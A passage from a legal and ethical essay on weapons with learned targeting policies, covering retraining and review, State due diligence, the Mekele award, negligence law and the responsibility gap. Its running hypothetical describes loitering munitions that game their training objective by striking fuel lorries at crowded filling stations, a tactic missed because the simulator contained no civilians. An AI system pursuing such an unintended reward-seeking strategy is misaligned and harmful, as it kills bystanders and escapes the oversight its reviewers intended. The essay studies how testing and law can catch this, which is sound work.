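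The Cove describes Australia's position at the international talks as "permissive in form". Australia prefers to rely on controls throughout a weapon's life. In a 2019 paper for those talks, it described a "system of control" that begins with law and design and continues through testing, training and use to evaluation afterwards. Unlike a single review before fielding, this system gives people a later chance to catch what the tests missed. But the people at each stage may assume that another stage has dealt with the difficult question, so that nobody has to decide again whether the weapon is still lawful.

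### Three ways a weapon can change after its review

A weapon that learns in service changes itself. If reusable attack drones adjust their model weights after every sortie, ten drones that started with the same learned policy may soon have ten different ones, none of which the reviewer has tested. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so whatever it has learned is lost unless it transmits this to others first.

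With retraining, the developers collect recordings from the field, train a new version on their own computers and send it to the whole stock. This produces one new policy instead of ten, and testers can examine it on a computer before release.

A field modification leaves the learned policy's weights unchanged but alters something around the policy. A unit might fit a new camera, load a heavier warhead or take the munitions to a country where fuel lorries look different. The policy then receives different inputs, or its decisions have different effects. Under the American directive, a change in surroundings or targets can require new senior approval even if the software is unchanged.

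The directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes" after the initial operational trials. It does not mention in-service learning by name, but a drone that rewrites its weights after every sortie would need testing each time. Yet the directive also requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Armed forces want that ability because an enemy will change its decoys within weeks, but each reprogramming creates another version for testers and lawyers to examine.

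Some of the retesting rules suit older software better. They direct testers to identify new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. A munition might have three main states: searching, tracking and diving. After retraining, it could move through the same three in the same order but dive at lorries instead of launchers. A test for new states would not detect this change unless the testers had defined the states to include the type of target.

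McFarland and Assaad (2023), who studied legal reviews of weapons that learn in the field, accept repeated field reviews only within limits. Limits are necessary for a review to be meaningful. The obvious one is to freeze the part of the policy that chooses targets and let the drone learn only about flying, such as how to correct for wind. Even then, what the drone learns about flying can change how it engages targets. For example, if it learns to circle on less power, it can wait longer, and the same target-choosing rule may then lead it to wait over a filling station.

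A stricter arrangement would let the drone record what it has learned but not act on it until engineers had saved the new version, tested it and released it. This would in effect turn in-service learning into retraining. The delay would remove much of the military appeal of a weapon that adapts by itself. But testers would have a fixed version to examine, which answers part of Lundgren and Wood's objection to weapons that learn in real time.

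### How would anyone know that a change is material?

Buchan holds that only material changes need another legal review. This is sensible up to a point, because a State that repeated the review for every trivial correction would soon stop doing it properly. Similarly, the American rule on senior approval requires new approval for a modified weapon if it differs so substantially that it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

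Whether the first approval still covers a retrained weapon therefore depends largely on how officials worded it. If they approved munitions that "attack launchers and support vehicles", a retrained version that switches almost entirely from launchers to lorries is still within scope. If the approval recorded that about 80 per cent of attacks in testing were on launchers, none of them near civilians, the same switch would plainly fall outside it. Reviewers can make this much easier to judge by describing the weapon's tested behaviour in the approval as well as its purpose.

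Engineers can often judge a change to a conventional program by reading it, but they cannot judge retraining this way. Retraining may alter nearly every weight slightly without affecting any decision that matters, while a small change to the training data may shift behaviour significantly. So the number of altered weights and the amount of new data are poor guides to whether a lawyer should review the weapon again.

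Testers can compare the decisions of the old and new versions of the munitions by running both through the same simulated engagements, with the same weather, traffic and enemy moves. At one engagement per second, 15,000 engagements would take each version a little over four hours. If the two versions chose a different target, time or place in 30 of them, a lawyer spending five minutes on each recording could watch all 60 recordings in five hours. Some differences may be due to chance, so the testers should also run the old version through the same engagements twice to see how often its choices change.

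Comparing totals would not be enough. Suppose the old and new versions each struck near civilians in 40 engagements, but only 10 of these were the same. Retraining would have removed 30 dangerous strikes and introduced 30 others that no lawyer has seen, without changing the total.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a State treats an update as material when it changes more than 1 per cent of decisions, and each monthly update changes 0.2 per cent. No single update reaches the threshold, but after a year up to 2.4 per cent of decisions may differ from those of the version the lawyers approved. The State can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that had a legal review, rather than with the previous month's version. The sixth update could then trigger a new review.

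Any single percentage is a crude threshold for repeating a legal review. Lawyers may have no reason to care if the new version takes a different route to the same launcher in a tenth of engagements, but they should review it again at once if it makes even one new strike on a lorry outside a school.

Buchan's position and Australia's are easier to reconcile than they look. A State must test a change to know whether it is material, so limiting legal review to material changes depends on a technical check of every change. The check can be largely automatic, and lawyers need to return only when it finds something legally significant. For a weapon updated monthly, checking every change is already fairly close to oversight throughout its life.

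The comparison misses anything the simulator omits, such as the lorries parked in villages. Before each comparison, testers should therefore add situations from recent operations to the set, including any that surprised the people who were there. They also need to repeat some live trials periodically, because the simulator may not include field modifications such as a new camera.

### The talks in Geneva

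No international agreement sets a common standard for testing or repeat review. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that repeat the duty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful and call for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. The principles do not specify how thoroughly testers should look for unexpected behaviour, or when a retrained weapon needs another review.

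A growing number of States and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Cove reports that 42 States called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. The expert group produced its report in 2026, and in November the treaty's parties decided to continue the talks until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The report cannot oblige a State to test a weapon. Parties to Additional Protocol I remain bound by Article 36 in the meantime, but each will decide how many trials a review needs and which updates to treat as material.

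## Does due diligence require a State to look for unexpected strategies?

States have not agreed on how much testing a weapon needs, but international law has a general standard, due diligence, which requires a State to take the measures reasonably available to prevent a harm. Courts judge compliance by what the State did. A State that tested its munitions thoroughly might therefore comply even if they later killed motorists, but it might be in breach if it never tested them, even if good tests could have missed the problem.

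### A duty to try

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between States, gave the best-known statement of the standard in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. It described the duty to prevent genocide as "one of conduct and not one of result". The court found that Serbia had breached this duty at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in 1995. Serbia had not itself committed the genocide, but it had influence over those forces and did nothing to stop them.

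Serbia's duty began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, so a State cannot escape the duty by avoiding the facts. Nor could Serbia defend itself by arguing that its best efforts might have failed. By the same reasoning, a State that never looked for unlawful tactics could not excuse itself by arguing that a search would have missed the lorry tactic. But it might not have to pay compensation for the deaths. The court ordered none for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because nobody had proved that Serbian efforts would have saved the victims.

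The court said in 2007 that it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. It applied the same reasoning to the environment in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind States, but they strongly influence courts and lawyers.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) is the closest precedent for testing. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising pulp mills on the river between them. The ICJ held that a State has not exercised due diligence if it fails to assess in advance a project that may significantly harm its neighbour. Customary law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each State decides that for itself, taking into account the project's size and likely harm. States therefore have a lot of discretion, but an assessment of the mills that ignored the river would still be inadequate. Trials of the loitering munitions have much the same defect if they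 ignore motorists.

### What raises or lowers the standard

In its climate opinion, the ICJ said that the standard of due diligence rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and that States must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge both. This is the nearest the case law comes to a duty to look for something nobody has yet seen. A State that knows little about its munitions' tactics therefore has more reason to investigate them. The court also expects States to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, although the cost may affect what it can reasonably expect of a particular State.

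The standard also changes over time. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures once diligent enough may fall short when scientific or technological knowledge improves. The opinion concerned States that sponsor companies to mine the deep ocean floor. In 2015, a State could fairly cite Boulanin's report that nobody had a reliable way to test advanced autonomous weapons. That excuse is weaker now that researchers have published methods for adaptive stress testing and adversarial training, and the Pentagon recommends adversarial testing in its guidebook.

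The Chamber held that a State fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is inconclusive. According to a note from the American Society of International Law, the Chamber applied this rule beyond the mining regulations before it and saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

The two courts differ more on capacity. The ICJ expects more of a rich State than a poor one, and accepts that a State without the means to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault. In *Deep Seabed Mining*, Poisel reads the Chamber's opinion as setting the highest standard for every sponsoring State, whatever its wealth. The Chamber worried that mining companies would otherwise seek sponsors with lax rules.

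The Chamber's approach seems to fit weapons better. A State chooses to buy loitering munitions, and the people at the filling station are in the same danger whether the buyer is rich or poor. A lower standard for poor States would also give manufacturers a market for weapons that better-equipped customers would reject. A small State can't reasonably be expected to build its own test range, but it can ask the seller for test results, fly the munitions only over empty desert, or do without them.

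### Three routes to a duty to test

Due diligence describes how carefully a State must carry out a duty, but the duty must come from another rule. Three rules could impose a duty to look for unexpected strategies.

| Rule | Does it bind States outside Additional Protocol I? | When does it apply? | Does it reach the developer's laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably not | From study to adoption, in peace or war | Yes, if the State is developing the weapon |
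| Duty to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions | Yes | In all circumstances, but it probably requires a weapons review only before fielding | Only indirectly |
| Feasible precautions in attack | Yes, as customary law | When forces plan, decide on and carry out attacks | Only through the information commanders need |

Article 36 gives reviewers the earliest access, including to the training score and the simulator. But if a company develops the munitions at its own expense, the duty may not arise until a State considers buying them. The bigger weakness is that the United States, Israel and Turkey, which all make military drones, are not parties to the Protocol.

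Every State is a party to the Geneva Conventions, so the duty to "respect and ensure respect" binds all of them. The ICRC reads this duty as requiring those who fight a war to determine whether their weapons can be used lawfully, and to make sure they are used lawfully. Buchan thinks it also obliges States to do everything possible to ensure that everyone on their territory complies with the law of war.

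The State's need for evidence is a more convincing reason to extend due diligence to a private laboratory than the conduct of the laboratory's engineers, since an engineer who writes a bad training score has not yet violated the law of war. A State can't ensure that its munitions will comply with the law without knowing what they do, and some of the records it needs will exist only if the laboratory kept them.

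The duty to take precautions applies much later. It covers what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. According to the ICRC, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so before activation the commander must assess every strike it might make, using information from all sources reasonably available. On a narrow reading, a commander who relied on a misleading manual has done everything feasible, and nobody has broken the rule. A broader reading holds that the State as a whole owes the precautions, so it cannot claim they were unfeasible because it failed to collect the information. The best-known award on precautions in an air attack gives the broader reading some support.

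### The bombing of Mekele

On 5 June 1998, a few weeks into their war, Eritrea and Ethiopia bombed each other's airports. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) describes how Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to the Ethiopian city of Mekele. The first strafed the airport at about 2.45 p.m., and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway at about 3.30. At about 5 p.m. the third dropped two cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. An hour later the fourth bombed the same neighbourhood. Ethiopia reported 53 civilians killed, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

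Each aircraft had an aiming computer that was supposed to release the bombs at the right moment after the pilot lined up the target and pressed a switch. Eritrea said it had set the third aircraft's computer for anti-aircraft defences at least four kilometres from Ayder, and the fourth's for the airport. It called the 5 p.m. strike an accident and denied that the fourth aircraft had hit the neighbourhood. Ethiopia argued that two errors in the same place were so unlikely that the strikes must have been deliberate.

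The commission accepted neither account. One witness had seen the first strike and then been injured in the second, and video, hospital records and a Reuters report supported this testimony. But the commission did not believe that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, because Eritrea had every reason to use its few aircraft against Ethiopia's stronger air force. The commission never found out whether inexperienced programmers had loaded the same wrong data into both computers, or whether the third pilot had released early, perhaps to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth had aimed at the smoke.

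The commission held Eritrea liable anyway, applying the rule on feasible precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It did not question Eritrea's choice of target or weapon, and it accepted that Eritrea had to use some inexperienced pilots and ground crew. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which the commission said clearly indicated "a lack of essential care in conducting them".

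Eritrea's response to the strikes weakened its case. The deputy commander of its air force questioned only the third pilot, who claimed to have hit the target. He did not question the fourth pilot or have either aircraft's computer inspected, and the commission received no evidence of later changes in training or doctrine. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots. Because Eritrea held all the critical information and withheld it, the commission drew adverse inferences, counting the missing evidence against Eritrea. It found Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage from both strikes.

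The award matters for States outside the Protocol because Eritrea had not yet joined even the Geneva Conventions in 1998, but both sides treated the main rules on attacks as customary law, and the commission agreed. The award also matters for learned tactics because the commission held Eritrea liable for strikes that the commission could not explain and did not think were intended. If munitions kept hitting crowded filling stations, the State would similarly hold the training records, test results and flight logs. A tribunal could ask for them and draw its own conclusions if the State refused.

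However, the commission listed bad data as one possible cause and criticised how Eritrea carried out the operation. It did not hold that Eritrea should have tested its aiming computers. Data loaded at an airbase on the day of an attack are also much closer to that attack than a training score written in a laboratory three years earlier. A lawyer can argue that the same reasoning covers the training score, but the commission did not make that argument.

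Its inference from results also needs care. If careful crews made an error this large in 1 run out of 100, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least two such errors in three runs would be about 1 in 3,400. Carelessness would then be a much better explanation. That calculation does not work for the munitions, because copies of one learned policy do not fail independently. A single flaw that careful testers missed could cause fifty strikes on filling stations. Once the first few strikes were known, however, the State would have no good excuse for not investigating.

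### The case for a duty to look

No court appears to have ruled that a State broke the law by failing to look for a weapon's unexpected tactics. The case for such a duty combines the three rules with the factors that set the level of care.

States know about the risk. Specification gaming is well documented, and the American directive has mentioned emergent behaviour since 2012. The ICRC quotes a 2021 draft from the Geneva talks warning that self-learning "could introduce a risk of unpredictability". The same training methods produced the known examples, so there are at least plausible indications of a risk. It is unclear how common emergent engagement strategies are, because there is no public record of a fielded weapon producing one.

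Some methods of searching for these tactics are cheap compared with developing the weapon, such as adding motorists to the munitions' simulation and running it again. Nobody has shown publicly that any method reliably finds unlawful tactics in weapons, but due diligence requires reasonable efforts, whether or not they succeed. The harm is also extremely grave, since people die and every copy of the munition may use the same tactic.

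Together, these points make a strong case that a State must now make some deliberate effort to find unexpected strategies before it fields a weapon with learned tactics. It cannot be expected to predict the lorry tactic, just as a drug regulator cannot predict which side effect a new medicine will have. Regulators still require trials because they know that some side effects are likely.

The duty would vary by weapon. For the munitions, testers should at least list the people and objects missing from the simulator, search for unlawful attacks as well as run planned scenarios, check the most worrying results in live trials, and give everything to the legal reviewer. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles far out at sea needs less. A State would also have to enforce its rules. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ required "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which a State might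 lack if it had strict testing rules but hardly any staff to apply them.

### No agreed standard and little practice

The lack of a standard for finding unexpected strategies does not necessarily excuse a State from looking for them. Customary law did not specify the content of an environmental assessment, yet the ICJ held that omitting one was a failure of due diligence. In its climate opinion, the court added that non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can help show what diligence requires.

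There are now some non-binding norms for autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft report from the Geneva talks, which included testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required that a weapon identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. This language doesn't set a number of trials, so it would be of little help in arguing that 3,000 were too few, though it would greatly strengthen a case against a State that had run none or had run them all in a simulation without civilians.

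A stronger objection is that few States do this kind of testing. Few are known even to review their weapons, so customary international law probably does not yet include a separate rule requiring States to search for emergent tactics. Vestner and Borgesano find that scholars disagree even on whether the general duty to review weapons is customary.

Sparse State practice does not release parties to the Protocol from Article 36, because a treaty binds its parties whether or not they comply with it. The rule on precautions also still applies. But a tribunal deciding what was reasonable might well look at what comparable armed forces do, and hesitate to condemn a State for omitting a test that almost no one runs. The ICRC acknowledges that States disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law. There is therefore a good argument that a State outside the Protocol must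 search for unexpected strategies before fielding a weapon, but this duty is not an established rule.

### Urgency and impossibility

A State under invasion can't spend two years on trials, and the definition of "feasible" takes military circumstances into account. The Mekele commission made a similar allowance when it accepted Eritrea's use of inexperienced crews. But urgency justifies skipping only the steps there is no time for. If developers can retrain the munitions overnight to recognise a new decoy, they can usually also run a few thousand simulated engagements that include civilians.

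Urgency also becomes a weaker excuse as the war goes on, since a State that fields the munitions in the first week can continue testing them in the second. Until it has the results, it can limit the munitions to areas where it does not expect civilians. Article 36 has no exception for urgency, though wartime pressure would surely affect what a court expected of a careful review.

The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could hit the same launcher and let its operator call off the attack when a bus arrived, the rule might require the commander to use the drone instead.

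Finally, the law cannot require the impossible. The Mekele award expressly excludes precautions that are "practically impossible", and nobody can test every situation a weapon may encounter. A State that made a serious search but missed a rare tactic would therefore have a good defence. That defence would not cover a State that fielded a weapon after finding serious testing impossible, because it could always have decided not to field it.

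Refusing to field a weapon can also lead to deaths. Suppose the only other way to stop the launchers is unguided artillery, which would kill an average of two bystanders for each launcher destroyed. If tests suggest that the munitions would kill no more than one, keeping them out of service until testers understand them fully would probably harm more civilians than using them. The duty to choose the means that minimises civilian harm would then favour the munitions. But the State can make this comparison only if it has tested the munitions well enough to estimate the harm they would do.

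### The ICRC's proposed prohibition

The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and already unlawful as an indiscriminate attack. On this view, a State that fields munitions without understanding what they will do is not excused by having searched thoroughly for unlawful tactics, though that might be a sufficient defence if due diligence were the only requirement.

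The ICRC wants a treaty to make this explicit. It supports a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict all others (ICRC, 2026). An ICRC representative told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. The draft report from Geneva contained a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. In August the ICRC urged States to keep that text and begin negotiating a treaty in 2027, but the States' November decision did not include a mandate to negotiate one.

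The proposed predictability standard would require users to be able to predict a weapon's effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC expects weapons that incorporate machine learning, and some swarms, to have trouble meeting this standard, and is most concerned about those that change after activation. A State could argue that munitions with a frozen learned policy and a good test record are predictable enough. It would need to have looked for unexpected tactics to make that argument, so the prohibition would give States a strong practical reason to test.

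Another ICRC proposal would have addressed the lorry tactic directly by restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. An ordinary fuel lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, and a similar lorry may be supplying a hospital. The ICRC objects that the latest draft dropped this limit, which earlier versions included.

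If the limit had been in force, the developers could not have allowed attacks on ordinary lorries, and the munitions would have gained nothing by waiting over filling stations. The munitions could still have learned an unlawful way to attack launchers. If launchers slow down in villages, for example, the munitions might learn to strike them there, and the State would discover this before fielding only if its testers had put people in the villages.

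## Who is negligent if the strategy was not found?

Suppose the State fields the loitering munitions as the developers first trained them, in a simulation with no motorists. One munition dives at a fuel lorry at a crowded filling station and kills ten people. Due diligence concerns the conduct of the State as a whole, but the victims' relatives will also want to know which people or companies were at fault.

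To win a negligence claim, the relatives would have to show that a defendant owed the victims a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken, and caused the deaths through that breach. Moral blame depends on roughly the same conditions, but the immunities that keep many such claims out of court do not apply to it.

### Four people who could have found the tactic

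The developer has the clearest duty. In October 1989 a U.S. Navy S-3 Viking rolled into the sea seconds after leaving an aircraft carrier, and three of its crew died. The device that moved the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, should have switched at once to manual control if hydraulic pressure failed. It probably flickered between hydraulic and manual control and jammed. In *Gray v. Lockheed Aeronautical Systems Company*, Chief Judge Hatchett (1997) upheld a finding that the manufacturer had been negligent because its acceptance test for the device was inadequate. The test did not measure how fast the device switched or simulate the demands of flight. A test that did both would have revealed the faults. Lockheed was liable even though a subcontractor had written the test and the aircraft had passed all the Navy's acceptance tests.

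The munitions' developers made a similar omission. They knew that the munitions would attack support vehicles and that such vehicles stop where civilians are, yet they trained and tested the munitions in environments without civilians. Causation is also fairly easy to show, because a policy trained with motorists and a penalty for killing them would probably have behaved differently. It may be harder to identify the developer. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) points out that the components of AI-enabled weapons often come from several private companies. The firm that built the simulator may not have known that anyone would use it to train targeting.

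A tester has a duty to find out what the weapon does and to report the limits of the trials honestly. Testers who asked for a simulator with civilians but did not get the money have a good defence if they said so in their report. Testers who reported 3,000 clean trials without mentioning that the simulation contained no civilians do not have that defence. If the omission kept the reviewer from asking about civilians, it helped cause the deaths.

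Nobody expects the legal reviewer to find a flaw in a neural network, but a reasonable reviewer would ask about bystanders near support vehicles. A claim against the reviewer is weakest on causation, because in some countries the reviewer's findings are not binding. If the officials buying the weapon would have ignored an objection, the reviewer's failure to object did not cause the harm.

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a comparable problem. In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges in New York harbour. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous evening. Hand did not blame his absence for the barges breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored any protest from him. But if he had been aboard,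 he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner therefore recovered all of the collision damage but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The official who approves fielding has the simplest causal link to the deaths, because no munition would have flown without the approval. Breach depends on what the official knew or should have asked. The official cannot repeat the trials but can ask what they left out, and is best placed to weigh the answer against the military need. The barge case also suggests how to divide responsibility over time. If the munitions keep striking filling stations for a month because nobody has arranged to examine the flight logs, the official may be blameless for the first strike but at fault for the later ones.

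These people can all be negligent at once. Hand divided the loss from the sinking equally among three companies, so an official can't escape blame just by showing that the tester was careless too.

### How much searching is enough?

The barge case is better known for its method of deciding whether someone has taken enough care. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

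B < P × L

The printed opinion reverses the sign, but the wording is clear. Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no numbers into it. The harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime traffic was heavy, so it was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours. He added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", meaning that the attendant had to be free to go ashore sometimes.

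A precaution rarely removes a risk entirely, so its cost should be compared with the part of the expected loss it removes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the munitions have an unlawful strategy that will cause a loss of $100 million. Adding a directed search to the scripted tests would cost $3 million and raise the chance of detecting the strategy from 20 to 60 per cent, as in the earlier invented comparison. Assume that the developers fix whatever the testers find.

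| | Chance of missing the strategy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests only | 80% | 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 million = $8 million |
| With the extra search | 40% | 0.10 × 0.40 × $100 million = $4 million |

The search is worth $4 million and costs $3 million, so omitting it is negligent.

Now suppose that only half the strategies the search finds carry over to the field. The rest depend on quirks of the simulator, and fixing them protects nobody. The search is then worth only $2 million, and omitting it is not negligent. Omitting it stops being negligent once the share that carries over falls below 75 per cent, and nobody has measured that share for any weapon. The 10 per cent figure is equally uncertain. If it were 7 per cent, the search would be worth $2.8 million even if every strategy carried over, and omitting it would not be negligent. Experts for the relatives and for the developer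 could each choose defensible figures and reach opposite conclusions.

The test is more useful for cheap precautions. If adding motorists to the simulation costs $50,000, it is worth doing even if it raises detection by only one percentage point, because that point is worth $100,000. The developers would have no excuse for leaving motorists out under any plausible change to the other figures.

They might reply that hardly anyone in the industry tests this way. Custom has some weight in negligence law, but it is not a complete defence. Hand cited an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner that broke loose with nobody aboard, even though leaving vessels unattended was the custom in that harbour. He left open whether custom might excuse an attendant's absence at night.

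### The price of a life

The $100 million in the example represents ten deaths at $10 million each. If only half the strategies carry over, the search prevents an average of 0.2 deaths for $3 million, or $15 million per life saved. Omitting the search counts as reasonable only because someone valued a life at less than $15 million.

A court might arrive at a much lower price. In the Viking case, three officers died in the same crash, and the awards for lost financial support were $1.5 million for one officer's wife, $1.2 million for another's wife and mother, and $600,000 for the third's mother. If the developers valued each motorist at $500,000 because people in that country earn little, the total loss would be $5 million and the search would be worth at most $200,000. They could then skip the search because the people at risk were poor. The Hand test permits valuing lives by income but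 doesn't require it, and using a single figure for everybody would avoid this result.

The test also adds up costs and benefits without considering who bears or receives them. That is fairly harmless among barge owners, who share a harbour and put one another's vessels at risk. But the munitions' maker saves $3 million while motorists bear a risk they never agreed to and gain nothing from the saving.

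Testers have to stop at some point, and any stopping point implies a price on lives, so refusing to set one doesn't solve the problem. It is better to use one high figure for everyone and treat the result as the minimum care required. A developer who falls short of that minimum has little excuse, but one who meets it may still owe the motorists more care.

### When a search would probably have failed

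If the developers were negligent to skip the $3 million search, the relatives in an ordinary civil claim must still show that it would more likely than not have found the tactic. Out of 100 unlawful strategies, the scripted tests miss 80, and the extra search would find 40 of those. The chance that it would have found this one is therefore 50 per cent, and the relatives need more than 50. If half of what the search finds doesn't carry over to the field, the chance is 25 per cent.

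A developer could therefore be clearly negligent and never pay anything. Some American courts let patients claim for the chance of survival they lost through a doctor's mistake. A similar rule here would give the relatives half their damages and developers more reason to search.

Sometimes it will be clear afterwards that no available search would have found the strategy. Suppose the munitions kill people in a village because the enemy began parking lorries there after the munitions were fielded, and no tester could reasonably have thought to simulate that. The developers were just as careless in not searching, and people can criticise them for it, but their failure to search did not cause the deaths.

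The relatives could argue instead that the State was wrong to field the munitions, or to fly them over inhabited areas. Causation would then be easy to prove, because the victims would be alive if the munitions had stayed in storage, but breach would be harder. The expected loss with scripted tests only is $8 million, so fielding the munitions passes the Hand test if withholding them would sacrifice $50 million of military value. Flying them over villages still fails the test if flying them only over empty desert would sacrifice $5 million and remove nearly all the risk.

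Successful testing could justify using the munitions over a wider area. If the extra search reduced the expected loss to $4 million, the Hand test would no longer require a restriction costing $5 million. But officials who know that no search can find this kind of tactic can reduce the risk only by restricting or withholding the munitions.

### When a careful search finds nothing

The hardest case is one in which everybody did their job. The developers simulated motorists, the testers ran the extra search, the lawyer watched the recordings and the official asked what was missing. Nobody found an unlawful strategy, but the munitions had one, and people died because of it. On the invented figures, there was still about a 4 per cent chance that the munitions had such a strategy even though the review had found none.

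Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that it is unfair to hold the makers or operators of a learning machine responsible for behaviour they could not predict or control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, and that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could properly bear responsibility for a highly autonomous weapon's choices. He therefore concluded that using one would be unethical.

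Other philosophers reply that we can trace blame back from the moment of harm to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for deciding to drink and drive. The official could not control the munition's dive, but did choose to field a weapon with a known blind spot. Sparrow partly agrees, accepting that people who deploy a weapon after its makers have disclosed its limitations take on the risk of those limitations. He thinks assigning them that risk becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

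Regan and Davidovic offer a way to judge the earlier choice. They argue that a State must prepare for war in ways that reduce the risk of fighting it unjustly, which includes rigorous testing and legal review before deployment. They want testers to compare the weapon with alternatives, including a human doing the same task, and armed forces to introduce it gradually. They quote a comparison with medical residents, who get more independence as they gain experience. For the munitions, a gradual introduction could mean a first month over empty desert and a second over roads with little traffic, with somebody checking the logs before each extension.

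A State that skipped these steps would be to blame for a choice it fully controlled, even if nobody could predict the munition's attack. This answers Matthias and Sparrow in the original lorry example, where the missing motorists were easy to notice, but not in cases where the State took every step, because Regan and Davidovic think it may be necessary to accept some risk of failure, with an emphasis on making weapons fail harmlessly.

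Hatchett also upheld a finding that Lockheed was strictly liable for the defective aircraft, a rule that applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". Under a similar rule for munitions, the relatives could be compensated without waiting for the argument over negligence to be settled. That might not satisfy them, since people who lose a family member often want somebody to answer for it.

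### Does tracing prove too much?

Every weapon carries some residual risk. Armies know that a few shells will fall short and that some bombs will fail to explode until a child picks them up. Knowingly accepting a risk is not enough for blame, because otherwise every official who approved a weapon would be to blame for every accident with it. Davidovic and Regan's *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* compares AI-enabled weapons to nuclear power plants and airlines, where complicated and closely linked parts make some accidents "normal". We don't hold an official responsible for every crash because they approved the airline.

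Tracing therefore also requires that accepting the risk was unreasonable. This condition still assigns blame in the case of the missing motorists, but it does not blame the official if the search was careful, so the responsibility gap reappears in the case that troubled Matthias. The gap is less alarming than he suggests, because we already accept that nobody is to blame when a well-made shell falls short after careful aiming, and we don't usually conclude that artillery is unethical.

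Sparrow could reply that a gunner at least chose the target, whereas no person chose to strike the filling station. That difference matters less if an official deliberately let the munitions select targets within known limits and had good evidence about how they would do it, but it matters a lot if the official had no such evidence.

Tracing also depends on how precisely the official must foresee the harm. Nobody foresaw munitions waiting over filling stations, so requiring that much foresight would excuse everybody. The barge case supports a looser standard, because Hand thought the owner could reasonably expect careless work in a busy wartime harbour and did not require the owner to foresee a tanker's propeller. An official who knows that the simulation has no civilians can foresee that the munitions might attack near civilians in ways nobody has tested. That seems specific enough, though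 knowing only that all software has undiscovered faults does not.

Regan and Davidovic argue that a State should also avoid developing AI-enabled weapons in ways that frighten other States into fielding theirs untested. They advise against boasting of a decisive advantage or talking of an arms race. This is good advice, but if a rival's untested munitions then killed civilians, blaming the deaths on a minister's speech would go too far. The rival's officials chose to field the munitions and could have tested them first.

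### What courts allow

In the United States, the relatives would face several obstacles before a court considered who had been negligent. Federal law generally bars claims against the government over discretionary decisions, even badly made ones, and over the military's combatant activities in wartime. The relatives would therefore probably sue the manufacturer.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a Marine copilot who survived a helicopter crash but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward. The justices reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety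 against combat effectiveness, and that courts should not second-guess the government's choice in lawsuits.

An emergent strategy fits this defence badly because, by definition, nobody specified the strategy. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. An order for munitions that prevent a certain number of rocket launches looks much more like the air conditioner order than like an order for a particular hatch. In the Viking case, Lockheed's defence failed partly because the company could show only a general description of the device, not a precise design that the Navy had approved. A munitions maker would have a better argument if government engineers had examined and approved the training score and the contents of the simulator.

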